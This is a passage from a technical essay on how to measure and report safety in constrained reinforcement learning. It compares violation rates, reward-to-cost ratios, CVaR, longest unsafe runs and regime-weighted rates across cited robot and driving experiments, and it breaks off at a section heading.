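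Whether the gate helps depends on what the cost is divided by. Cars with the gate have the lowest cost per episode and per unit of path length. Per unit of progress toward the goal, the three methods with an image bonus have almost the same cost, because the gated cars drove the furthest of the three but made the least progress.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the result of a comparison. In a separate set of tests, Tetteh and Fleming compared the gated method with two versions of PPO-Lag. The matched version used the same number of policy updates per batch of data and the same starting multiplier as the gated method. The unmatched version, shown in the table above, differed in both. The percentages come from the first 20 test episodes of each run, and the mean costs come from 50.

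| | Runs | Episodes with a cost above 100 | Episodes with a cost above 25 | Mean episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated method | 5 | 8.0% | 18.0% | 22.1 |
| PPO-Lag, matched | 2 | 2.5% | 17.5% | 10.7 |
| PPO-Lag, unmatched | 3 | 18.3% | 26.7% | 108.6 |

The gated method appears to cut very high-cost episodes by more than half compared with the unmatched baseline, but to triple them compared with the matched one. The matched baseline is the fairer choice, but its 2.5% rate is one episode out of 40, from only two training runs. Nobody measured how far its cars drove, so the rate may be low because they moved less. Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety, which seems right.

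### Checking the limit first, then dominance

Ray and colleagues use two rules to compare agents on reward and safety. Any agent that meets the cost limit ranks above any agent that doesn't. Among agents that meet it and have trained for the same number of steps, one dominates another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

These rules never require a trade-off between reward and harm, but they often don't determine which agent is better. With a limit of 25, both agents in the opening example qualify, but neither dominates because the working agent has the higher return and the idle agent has the lower rate. With a limit of 1.5, the working agent exceeds it, so the idle agent ranks higher despite completing only 5% of its tasks.

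The same thing happens with real results. Ray and colleagues averaged each of five algorithms' scores over the 18 Safety Gym environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1 on each measure. The last column shows return divided by cost rate.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate | Return ÷ cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
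| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 1.25 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

Only TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag come close to meeting the limit, so they rank above the rest. Neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lag has the higher return and PPO-Lag has the slightly lower cost rate.

The dominance rule also pairs the final policy's return per episode with the cost rate over all of training. Suppose agents X and Y earn the same return in episodes of 1,000 steps. X has a cost rate of 0.02 over training and a final episodic cost of 24, while Y has a cost rate of 0.03 and a final episodic cost of 2. Both final costs are under the limit of 25 and X has the lower cost rate, so X dominates Y. That may be the right ranking if the robot is trained among people. If it is trained in simulation and then deployed, Y is the better choice because its final policy takes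 a twelfth as many unsafe steps. A comparison of trained agents should therefore measure return and cost in the same test episodes.

### Dividing reward by cost

A reward-to-cost ratio gives each agent a single number, so it always produces a ranking. Wang and colleagues report that a bonus for recovery actions improved this ratio by significantly reducing violations.

The ratio of reward to cost grows without bound as the cost approaches zero. An agent with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.01 scores 100. One with a reward of 100 and a cost of 2 scores only 50, although it may accomplish a hundred times as much at a cost within any reasonable limit. The score of 100 is also fragile, because a mean cost of 0.01 is one unsafe step in 100 episodes. One more unsafe step would halve the score, and one fewer would leave it undefined.

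When reward is negative, dividing it by cost gives less safe agents better scores. An agent with a reward of −10 and a cost of 1 scores −10, but if its cost rises to 10, its score improves to −1. Adding a constant to every agent's reward can also change the ranking, even though the agents' behaviour stays the same.

The ratio also doesn't account for the limit. In the Safety Gym table, CPO scores nearly as well as TRPO-Lag, although CPO's cost is far above the limit. PPO-Lag ranks last, below an algorithm that ignores safety, because its return fell by as large a proportion as its cost rate.

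Unsafe steps per completed task is a similar ratio, but inverted. One advantage is that a completed task has a fixed meaning, whereas the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Another is that an agent that has violations but completes no tasks gets an infinite or undefined score instead of a good one.

### Comparing returns at the same cost

Another approach is to hold safety fixed and compare the agents' rewards. This requires agents with the same cost, and giving them the same cost limit is not enough, because training may miss it. Tetteh and Fleming trained one method on the racing task with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Near the end of training its costs were 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5, so it exceeded every limit, and its cost changed little when the limit did. Two of those limits had only a single run each.

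Mixing policies is a way around this. If an operator picks one of two policies at random before each episode, the expected return and expected episodic cost are weighted averages of the two policies' values. In the room from the first section, for example, mixing the direct route and the detour can achieve a return of 8.5 at a cost of 1. A new agent with a return of 8.2 at the same cost is therefore worse than the mixture, which was already available. On a plot of return against cost, the new agent's point lies below the line joining the two policies.

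The mixing rule holds for episodic cost, but it holds for ρ only when both policies have the same mean episode length, because the policy with longer episodes contributes more steps.

Standing still is usually one of the available policies, and it suggests a simple test for idleness. Suppose it earns nothing and costs nothing. Running ordinary PPO in some episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest then achieves any cost between zero and PPO's own, with a proportional return. A method designed for safety ought to do better than that. On the racing task, PPO has a return of 1.45 at a cost of 342, which gives:

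| Method | Return | Return of part-time PPO at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, unmatched | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Image bonus and multiplier term | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Image bonus | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Image bonus, multiplier term and confidence gate | 0.13 | 0.07 |

CPO does worse than part-time PPO, though with three runs per method the difference could be chance. The other methods do better, so they have learned something besides staying still. None of them has learned to race, since completing one stage would earn 10.

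In the Safety Gym averages, part-time PPO with a cost rate of 0.245 would have a return of 0.245, and PPO-Lag has a return of 0.24. This comparison is rough because the cost rate includes the early part of training, before PPO-Lag learned to meet the limit. Its final policy is probably better than these averages.

The cost limit used for a comparison can also favour one method. Pan and colleagues set the limit for the constrained baselines to the average cost their own method had achieved. This treats all the baselines alike, but it tests them at a level where the new method is known to work. Plotting return against cost at several limits avoids having to choose one, but requires several times as much training.

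Such plots are also flawed, because they show averages. If half of an agent's episodes reach the goal and half stay within the limit, every episode that reaches the goal may also stay within the limit, or none may.

### Counting episodes that are both safe and successful

Girstl and colleagues avoid that ambiguity by checking both conditions in each episode. Their safe goal count is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal with every cost within its limit:

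$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{goal reached in episode } i \text{ and } C_i \le d\big),$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The share of recent episodes that pass is the safe goal rate. An idle agent scores zero on both, however low its ρ.

They used the measure to compare their method, SafeDSR, with existing ones in grids of one, two and three rooms. In one room, two methods with feedback-controlled penalties ended above 80%, while SafeDSR settled at around 70%. Only SafeDSR passed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. The results for average reward and cost were similar, as most of the other methods had either a high reward with a high cost or a low reward with a low cost. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR for these tasks and ran most of the others with default settings, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

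The count of safe, successful episodes favours fast agents when all agents train for the same number of steps. In 500,000 steps, an agent with 50-step episodes completes 10,000 of them. If 60% are safe and successful, its count is 6,000. An agent with 100-step episodes has a count of only 5,000, even if every episode is safe and successful. The faster agent ranks higher despite 4,000 episodes that failed or broke the limit. The safe goal rate ranks the slower agent higher, at 100% against 60%.

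Neither the count nor the rate distinguishes degrees of harm. With a limit of 5, an episode with 6 unsafe steps and one with 600 both fail, and so does an episode in which the agent stood in a corner and did no harm. This insensitivity to extreme outliers is a drawback in a safety report, as it is with the interquartile mean, although Girstl and colleagues see it as an advantage. The report should therefore give the mean episodic cost beside the safe goal rate.

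The condition is also stricter than a limit on average cost. A policy whose episodes alternate between costs of 0 and 10 satisfies an average limit of 5, but at most half of its episodes can count as safe.

### Which rewards belong in the return

All these comparisons except the safe goal count need a return, and many training methods change the reward, which can inflate the return. On Tetteh and Fleming's racing task, one of their CPO variants logged a return of 63.88, while the unmatched PPO-Lag logged 0.74. But 63.63 of the 63.88 came from the image bonus. The variant's return from the task itself was about 0.24, about a third of PPO-Lag's.

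The bonus at each step was 0.1 times a score between 0 and 1, and the score averaged about 0.64. Over 1,000 steps this adds up to roughly 64, whether or not the car makes any progress. Since each completed stage earns a reward of 10, a reader could easily have thought a logged return of 64 meant that the car had completed six stages.

The bonus that Wang and colleagues use rewards the task policy for choosing actions close to those of the recovery policy when the robot is at high risk. This may be a good way to teach recovery, but counting the bonus in the return would credit a robot for getting into danger.

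The reported reward should also exclude penalties, because the multiplier λ changes during training. Suppose a completed task gives a reward of 10, so the working agent averages 9 per episode and the idle agent 0.5. With λ = 1, their penalised returns are 7 and −0.5. With λ = 10, they are −11 and −9.5, which puts the idle agent ahead even though neither agent has changed its behaviour. Listing the penalised return beside the cost would also count each violation twice.

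Reward shaping is less of a problem when it is part of the benchmark, because it applies to every agent on the same terms. The Safety Gym tasks, for example, give a small reward for every move towards the goal. A time penalty can even help. In the grid used by Girstl and colleagues, each step subtracts 0.01 from the return and reaching the goal adds 1, so an agent that spends 1,000 steps without reaching the goal has a return of −10, and one that arrives after 50 steps has 0.5. Every agent should be tested on the task's original reward, whatever reward it trained on.

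### The fewest numbers that expose an idle agent

Readers can identify the idle agent in the opening example from the violation rate and the completion rate. It has a violation rate of 0.001 but completes only 5% of tasks, while the other agent has a violation rate of 0.010 and completes 90%. If the mean episode length is also reported, readers can calculate the episodic cost and the number of unsafe steps per completed task. All three numbers should come from the same test episodes.

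In some tasks an agent can succeed more than once per episode. A Safety Gym robot, for example, gets a new goal each time it reaches one, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. In such tasks the mean number of goals per episode replaces the completion rate, and the same division gives unsafe steps per goal.

If no agent completes the task, dividing by completions is impossible, so a measure of partial progress has to be used instead. Progress has no natural scale, so the table also needs reference rows for a policy that stands still and an untrained policy. On FormulaOne-L2, the untrained policy that Tetteh and Fleming tested by accident made 1.09 units of progress along the track. Five of the six trained methods had much lower costs but averaged less progress than that.

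## Seeing how violations are spread over time and across episodes

The violation rate, completion rate and mean episode length are all averages. They can be identical for two robots even if one briefly enters a danger area on every crossing, while the other crosses safely nine times out of ten and spends much of the tenth crossing in a danger area.

### How a long run dilutes an early burst

Suppose a robot has 1,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 steps of training, and one per 1,000 steps from then on. Its rate since the start is 0.01 after 100,000 steps, 0.0019 after a million and 0.0011 after ten million. Cutting two logs to the same length makes a comparison between runs fairer, but each rate still mixes the early burst with everything that came later. Splitting the run into phases separates them:

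| Phase of training (steps) | Unsafe steps | Rate in this phase | Unsafe steps so far | Rate since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 900 | 0.001 | 1,900 | 0.0019 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 9,000 | 0.001 | 10,900 | 0.0011 |

The robot stopped improving after 100,000 steps, although its rate since the start kept falling. If a paper gives only the rates since the start, ρ₁ after n₁ steps and ρ₂ after n₂, a reader can recover the rate in between:

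$$\frac{n_2\,\rho_2 - n_1\,\rho_1}{n_2 - n_1}.$$

For the middle phase, the rate is (1,900 − 1,000)/900,000 = 0.001. The formula needs precise figures, because a rate of 0.0019 rounds to 0.00 at two decimals.

The rate since the start can overstate an agent's current danger even if the agent improves steadily. In the worst case that Xiong and colleagues analyse, total violation grows like the square root of the number of steps. If the total after n steps is a√n, the rate since the start is a/√n. The current rate is the slope of the total, which is half that, a/(2√n). An agent with a rate of 0.02 since the start would then have a current rate of 0.01.

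The cumulative count belongs in the table because a low current rate doesn't undo earlier harm. *SHAPO* (2026), which proposes a more cautious way of updating policies, calls low cumulative cost over training the primary objective of safe exploration. Harm during training matters more once training moves out of simulation. Ray and colleagues expect this move because some things, such as human-AI interaction, are hard to simulate.

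Phases are too coarse to show how violations cluster within them. Here are four robots that each drive 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and have 1,000 unsafe steps, so that ρ is 0.01 for all of them:

| Robot | Unsafe steps | Longest unbroken run | Mean cost of the ten worst episodes | Highest rate over any 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten single steps, evenly spaced, in every episode | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
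| B | One run of ten in every episode | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| C | One run of 100 in every tenth episode | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| D | One run of 100 in each of the first ten episodes | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |

Robot A might be acceptable if the danger is an overheating motor, since the motor can cool down between single unsafe steps. Robot C still has a serious fault after 100 episodes. Robot D may have learned to avoid unsafe states after ten episodes.

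### The longest unbroken run

EMCC, the metric that Eckel and colleagues proposed, is short for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. It is calculated from training episodes as follows:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.
2. Divide its length by the number of steps in the episode.
3. Take the highest result among the episodes collected for the same policy update.
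4. Average these maxima over a phase of training, such as the first third.

If an episode has the costs 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, its longest run of unsafe steps is three steps out of ten, so it scores 0.3, although half of its steps are unsafe. A higher score is worse.

Eckel and colleagues also built a lightweight test task, Circle2D. On one version, Circle2D-3, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over training. CPO is the older constrained method from the racing study. WCSAC penalises an estimate of the cost in bad outcomes instead of the average cost.

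| | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate over all of training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, second third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |

CPO's longest runs shrank relative to its episodes as training went on, while WCSAC's hardly changed. The cost rate shows neither trend.

However, comparing EMCC between these two methods is risky. An on-policy method such as CPO collects a batch of new episodes before each update, so the maximum covers 10 or 20 episodes. An off-policy method such as WCSAC learns from stored experience and updates far more often, so its maximum covers a single episode. Taking the maximum over more episodes raises its expected value, even if the agent behaves the same. Suppose each episode has a 10% chance of scoring 0.8 and otherwise scores 0.1. The expected maximum is 0.17 for one episode, 0.56 for ten and 0.71 for twenty.

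On Circle2D-3, this bias works against CPO, but CPO still has the lower scores, so the bias doesn't change the ranking. In the SafetyHopperVelocity comparison, it favours SAC-LB, the off-policy method that ranked as safer by EMCC early in training.

Dividing by episode length can also give a lower score to a robot that was in danger for longer. Eight unsafe steps in a row in a ten-step episode score 0.8, while 400 in a row in a 1,000-step episode score 0.4, though the danger lasted fifty times as long.

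This may explain WCSAC's scores. An episode's longest unsafe run can't exceed its total number of unsafe steps. So if each of WCSAC's scores comes from one episode and the cost is 0 or 1, its episodes were unsafe for at least half of their steps on average. Yet only 11% of all its training steps were unsafe. These figures can both be right only if the mostly unsafe episodes were short. For example, if two episodes each last ten steps, with eight unsafe steps in a row, and a third lasts 130 steps with none, the mean score is 0.53 but only 11% of the steps (16 of 150) are unsafe. A high EMCC is therefore weak evidence that WCSAC stayed in danger for long.

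The longest run is also sensitive to flicker, since one safe step in the middle of a 400-step unsafe run cuts the score roughly in half. The re-arming rules for counting entries are therefore useful here too. A simple alternative to EMCC is the longest run in steps or seconds, taken over the same number of episodes for each agent.

### The worst tenth of episodes

Even if the expected cost is low, a policy may occasionally produce a very costly episode, which *SHAPO* treats as a second thing to avoid. The usual measure of this risk is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes:

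$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

Here F_C⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay at or below. For α = 0.1 and 100 test episodes, the estimate is the average of the ten highest episodic costs. This estimate is 100 for robots C and D, although their mean episodic cost is 10.

The mean and the CVaR are linked. If m is the mean cost of the remaining episodes, then

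$$\bar C = \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} + (1-\alpha)\,m.$$

Since m can't be negative, the worst-tenth mean is at most ten times the overall mean. If the overall mean cost is 25, the worst-tenth mean can be as high as 250. The overall mean alone guarantees a worst-tenth mean of at most 25 only if it is 2.5 or less.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also by Tetteh and Fleming, applies the measure to standard methods. They ran the final policy of each training run for 100 episodes, each with a new layout and no randomness in the choice of actions. The limit was 25, and they call a policy tail-safe if its worst-tenth mean is within that limit. These are the results for PointGoal1, in which a simulated robot drives to a series of goals among danger areas. The last two columns follow from the identity above.

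| Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth mean | Share of all cost in the worst tenth | Mean cost of the other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% | 40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% | 40 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% | 43 |
| PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% | 36 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% | 6 |

CPO is the only method whose mean cost is within the limit. But the mean cost of its worst tenth of episodes was 5.6 times the limit, higher than for three methods whose overall mean cost was more than twice CPO's. Those episodes produced nearly three quarters of CPO's total cost, and its return was only about a ninth of the other three methods' return. A typical CPO episode was therefore safe and did little of the task.

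Each figure is an average over three training runs, or four for PPO-Lag, so a high worst-tenth mean could come from one bad run. For example, CPO's averages would be the same if its three runs had mean costs of 0, 0 and 57 and worst-tenth means of 0, 0 and 417. In that case, no single policy would be safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Listing the runs separately would distinguish a policy that fails in some episodes from a method that fails in some runs.

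Costs were even more concentrated on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box. OQ-SAC, the method Tetteh and Fleming adapted for the study, had a mean cost of 20 and a mean of 204 in its worst tenth of episodes. They give the ratio as 10.2, but it can't exceed 10 when costs can't be negative, so the mean must have been rounded down from at least 20.35. Nearly all of the cost therefore came from the worst tenth. The return was about zero, so the many clean episodes were not successful.

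#### What the share of safe episodes leaves out

The share of episodes within the limit doesn't replace a tail measure. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of danger areas in PointGoal1, training one OQ-SAC policy for each setting:

| Danger areas | Return | Episodes within the limit | Worst-tenth mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
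| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The policy with two danger areas has the highest share of safe episodes, yet its worst-tenth mean is nearly three times that of the policy with one. Its ten worst episodes have a total cost of 1,162. Four of them stayed within the limit and account for at most 100 of that, so the six unsafe episodes have an average cost of at least 177, seven times the limit. With one danger area, ten episodes exceeded the limit, but their average cost was only 40.9. An operator would prefer the policy with two danger areas to reduce the number of unsafe episodes and the policy with one to limit their severity, though the policy with two also earned no reward.

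Each setting had only one training run, so the table doesn't establish how the number of danger areas affects the tail.

#### How noisy the tail is

A worst-tenth mean from 100 episodes is the average of only the ten episodes with the highest cost. Suppose 5% of a policy's episodes have a cost of 400 and the rest have none. The true worst-tenth mean is 200. About nine out of ten tests of 100 episodes will include between two and eight episodes with a cost of 400, giving an estimate between 80 and 320. That is precise enough to show that this policy is far over a limit of 25, but not to rank it against one with a true value of 150.

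Like episodic cost, CVaR can make a robot that falls early look safe. It also ignores the order of episodes, so robots C and D have the same CVaR.

#### Whether training can bring the tail down

A stricter limit on the mean cost doesn't always help. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of strengthening the constraint, including methods that respond directly to the episodes with the highest cost. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

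On tasks where robots walk or run under a speed limit, several methods did bring the tail within the cost limit, including SAC-Lag with a stricter target. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, a single training run with a mean-cost limit of 10 instead of 25 produced a tail-safe policy with a return of 1,693.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled where a policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, all 200 test episodes of an OQ-SAC policy were within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On a button-pressing task, some safe OQ-SAC episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The explanation fits all eight tasks they tested. But every success was on a speed-limit task and every failure on a navigation task, so they acknowledge that some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

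### Rates over a moving window

Robot D differs from robot C only in when its bad episodes happened. A rolling rate makes this visible. At each step t, it is the violation rate over the last W steps:

$$\rho_W(t) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t} c_k.$$

The rolling rate depends heavily on the window length W. A burst of 50 unsafe steps raises the rate to 0.05 if W is 1,000, but only to 0.0025 if W is 20,000. Girstl and colleagues use a window of 20,000 steps for the trend lines of their safe goal rate. Because such a window covers only past steps, a short burst keeps the curve raised for up to W steps after it ends.

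Plotting a violation rate as the smoothed interquartile mean of the training runs at each point in time would hide a burst of violations in a single run, so it is better to plot each run as its own thin line.

A run's peak rate is the highest value of its rolling rate. It shows bursts, but it also rises with the length of the run. Suppose every step has an independent 0.01 chance of being unsafe, so there are no real bursts. In a run of 20 separate 1,000-step windows, the worst window contains about 16 unsafe steps on average, for a peak rate of 0.016. In a run of 200 such windows, the worst contains about 20, for a peak rate of 0.020. Peak rates are therefore comparable only between runs with the same length and the same W.

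### Violations after a change in conditions

Bursts often have a cause, such as a change in the agent's surroundings. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to merge into traffic where conditions such as density and the aggressiveness of other drivers could change between episodes. For a car trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, and no safety mechanism, the collision rate rose from 5.55% in constant conditions to 19.12% when conditions had a 50% chance of changing before each episode.

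One possible explanation is that the car crashes just after a change, before it has adapted. We can check this roughly from the averages by assuming that only the first episode after each change is more dangerous and that all other episodes keep the collision rate of 5.55%. The last column shows how high the collision rate in those first episodes would have to be to match the averages.

| Chance of a change before each episode | Collision rate | Rate needed in the first episode after a change |
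|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.55% | – |
| 5% | 9.34% | 81% |
| 15% | 9.90% | 35% |
| 30% | 18.83% | 50% |
| 50% | 19.12% | 33% |

This explanation is probably incomplete, because the needed rate varies from row to row without following a trend. Some traffic conditions may be harder than the constant ones, or a car that trains in changing traffic may drive worse all the time.

#### Switch-aligned rates

Measuring the violations around each change is a more direct test. Let τ₁ … τ_K be the steps at which conditions switch. The early rate averages the violation rate over the first H steps after each switch:

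$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=\tau_k}^{\tau_k+H-1} c_t.$$

A late rate is the violation rate over a window that starts some time after the switch. Suppose traffic changes every 10,000 steps, and a car has a violation rate of 0.05 for the first 1,000 steps after each change and 0.005 after that. Its overall rate is 0.0095. With H = 1,000, the early rate is 0.05, and a late rate over steps 3,000 to 5,000 after the switch is 0.005. Reporting both rates shows how dangerous a change is and how well the car recovers from it.

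In July 2026 the same author published an experiment that applied these measures to the merging task. The early window was 1,000 steps, the late window ran from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch, and the peak rate used W = 1,000. Each car trained with DQN for 20,000 steps, with ten seeds per version. The probability that conditions persisted was 0.5. Two safety mechanisms used a forecast of how much the traffic was about to change. If the forecast change was larger than the car had safely handled before, the "adjustment" subtracted a penalty from the training reward, and the "shield" replaced risky actions with safer ones.

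| Version | Early rate | Peak rate | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.0690 | 0.0840 | 0.0698 |
| Adjustment only | 0.0560 | 0.0415 | 0.0598 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 | 0.0335 | 0.0308 |
| Both | 0.0440 | 0.0535 | 0.0402 |

The car with both mechanisms has the lowest early rate, about a third below that of the car with neither, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. The car with only the shield has the lowest peak and late rates.

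But the windows are far too long to isolate recovery from a single switch. If conditions have a 0.5 chance of switching at each step, a 1,000-step window contains about 500 further switches. If conditions can switch only between episodes, as in the September experiment, a window would still contain about 25 switches if episodes lasted 20 steps. The July paper acknowledges that further switches can occur within a window, and describes its measures as conditional on a switch, not as recovery from a single one.

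With so many switches, the early windows cover almost the whole run, and the late windows cover almost all of it after the beginning, so both rates are close to the overall violation rate. The car without a safety mechanism fits this pattern, with 0.0690 early and 0.0698 late. Less frequent switching might not have solved this problem. The experiment also tested a persistence probability of 0.99, which would still mean about ten switches per 1,000 steps if conditions can change at every step. A cleaner test would change the traffic at fixed intervals longer than the late window, or use only switches that are not followed by another within that window.

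The table also contains an inconsistency. The peak rate is the maximum over 1,000-step windows, and each early window is one of these, so the peak can't be lower than the early rate. Yet it is lower with the adjustment only (0.0415 against 0.0560) and with the shield only (0.0335 against 0.0510). The late window consists of two 1,000-step windows, so its rate can't exceed the peak either, but with the adjustment only it is 0.0598.

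Chance can't explain this, because the order has to hold in every training run and therefore in the average of ten. Such numbers could arise if the peak was measured over a longer window than stated, or taken from only part of each run. The finding that the shield alone suppresses bursts best therefore needs to be checked by recalculating the peaks from the logs.

The July experiment reports no task return, so a car that rarely merged could have had a low rate in all three columns. In the September paper, which does report return, Tomashevskiy found that with a 30% chance of a change before each episode, the safety mechanism cut the DQN car's collision rate from 18.83% to 0.20%, while its final reward rose from 11.21 to 12.56. The car was still doing its task, unless most of that gain came from avoided crash penalties.

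## Comparing and reporting results across environment regimes

In Tomashevskiy's experiments, traffic conditions changed while a car was training. Researchers also test agents in several fixed regimes, such as light and dense traffic, and often combine the results into one violation rate. The combined rate can rank one agent as less safe than another even if it is safer in every regime.

### A pooled rate that reverses the order

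Suppose a tester runs two delivery robots, A and B, for 1,000 episodes each in calm conditions and 1,000 each in dense traffic.

| | A, calm | A, dense | A, pooled | B, calm | B, dense | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Total steps | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Unsafe steps | 20 | 1,600 | 1,620 | 160 | 600 | 760 |
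| ρ | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.0162 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.0076 |

Robot A's violation rate is half of Robot B's in calm conditions and two thirds of B's in dense traffic, but its pooled rate is more than twice B's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

The cause is where each robot spends its time. Robot A finishes quickly in calm conditions and keeps going in dense traffic, so 80% of its steps are in the more dangerous regime. Robot B is slow in calm conditions and falls early in dense traffic, so only 20% of its steps are there. The pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates in the regimes g,

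$$\rho = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\rho_g,$$

where n_g is the number of steps the agent took in regime g and n is its total. Each agent therefore gets its own weights. If both get a weight of one half per regime, the rates are 0.0105 for A and 0.016 for B. Any other weights also put A ahead, provided they are the same for both robots, because A has the lower rate in each regime.

The gap between the pooled rates splits into a part due to behaviour and a part due to exposure:

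$$\rho_A-\rho_B=\sum_g \bar w_g\,(\rho_{A,g}-\rho_{B,g})+\sum_g \bar\rho_g\,(w_{A,g}-w_{B,g}),$$

where w_{A,g} and w_{B,g} are the robots' shares of steps in regime g, and the bars mark averages over the two robots. The behaviour part is 0.5 × (−0.001) + 0.5 × (−0.010) = −0.0055, in favour of A. The exposure part is 0.0015 × (−0.6) + 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.0141, in favour of B. They add up to 0.0086, which is the difference between 0.0162 and 0.0076.

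The robots ran the same number of episodes in each regime and took the same total number of steps, but these two common precautions fail here. Giving both robots the same number of steps within each regime would have worked, for example by restarting B after every fall until it had taken 50,000 steps in dense traffic.

### Choosing the weights

The weights should describe the conditions in which the agent will work. If an operator expects a robot to spend 70% of its operating time in calm conditions and 30% in dense traffic, the weighted rate is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.020 = 0.0067 for A and 0.0104 for B. Weights taken from the test log would favor a robot that falls over in dense traffic, because each fall shortens its time there and so reduces the weight on dense traffic.

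Because ρ is a rate per step, averaging it across regimes requires weighting each regime by its share of operating time. This suits a patrol robot with fixed hours. A delivery robot's workload is measured in parcels, and its time in dense traffic depends on how quickly it gets through. For such a robot, it is better to average unsafe steps per completed task, weighting each regime by its share of tasks.

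If nobody knows the expected use, equal weights are a reasonable default, but they assume that the agent will spend half its time in dense traffic. This assumption matters most when the agents' safety ranking changes between regimes. For example, a robot C with a rate of 0.003 in calm conditions and 0.010 in dense traffic is less safe than A in calm conditions but safer in dense traffic. If q is the share of time spent in dense traffic, the two are equally safe when 0.002 × (1 − q) = 0.010 × q, so C is safer overall if dense traffic makes up more than a sixth of its time. A report can state this break-even share beside its chosen weights so that readers can apply their own forecast.

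A weighted average can also hide a rare but dangerous regime. If a robot spends 1% of its steps on ice and is unsafe on half of them, ice adds only 0.005 to the overall rate. Setting a separate limit on the unsafe rate in each regime prevents this.

The number of test episodes in each regime is a separate decision. A tester may well run most of the episodes in the dangerous regime, where rates vary more, and then give that regime a small weight. If the estimates from different regimes are independent, the variance of the weighted rate is

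$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_g w_g\hat\rho_g\Big)=\sum_g w_g^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\rho_g).$$

The tester should fix the weight given to each regime before seeing the results, because when the agents' ranking differs between regimes, it is easy to find plausible weights that favour one agent.

### Three driving settings with different winners

That is the situation in Tetteh and Fleming's main driving results. They trained cars in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, at three levels of difficulty. The baseline was PPO-Lag, and the new method added the image bonus and confidence gate from their racing experiments. Their headline measure is the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes with a cost above 4d, which is 100 because d is 25. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and don't end when a car collides with something or leaves the road, so the cost can go far above 100.

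The intervals come from bootstrapping the training runs. The last row shows a second set of cars trained with the same settings as the new method, with five seeds per level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Map size (blocks) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Seeds per method | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Test episodes per method | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Catastrophe rate, baseline | 14.0% | 26.0% | 31.6% |
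| Catastrophe rate, new method | 32.7% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +18.7 | +2.0 | −12.2 |
| 95% interval for the difference | +5.3 to +35.3 | −8.8 to +14.0 | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Catastrophe rate, new method retrained | 25.2% | 21.2% | 27.6% |

The new method had a lower catastrophe rate in nine of ten matched seeds on Hard, but a higher rate in all three on Easy. The bootstrap interval for Easy excludes zero, but bootstrap intervals from only three runs per method are too narrow. Tetteh and Fleming describe the Easy outcome as an important adverse result and say they have not identified its cause.

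#### The overall winner depends on the weights

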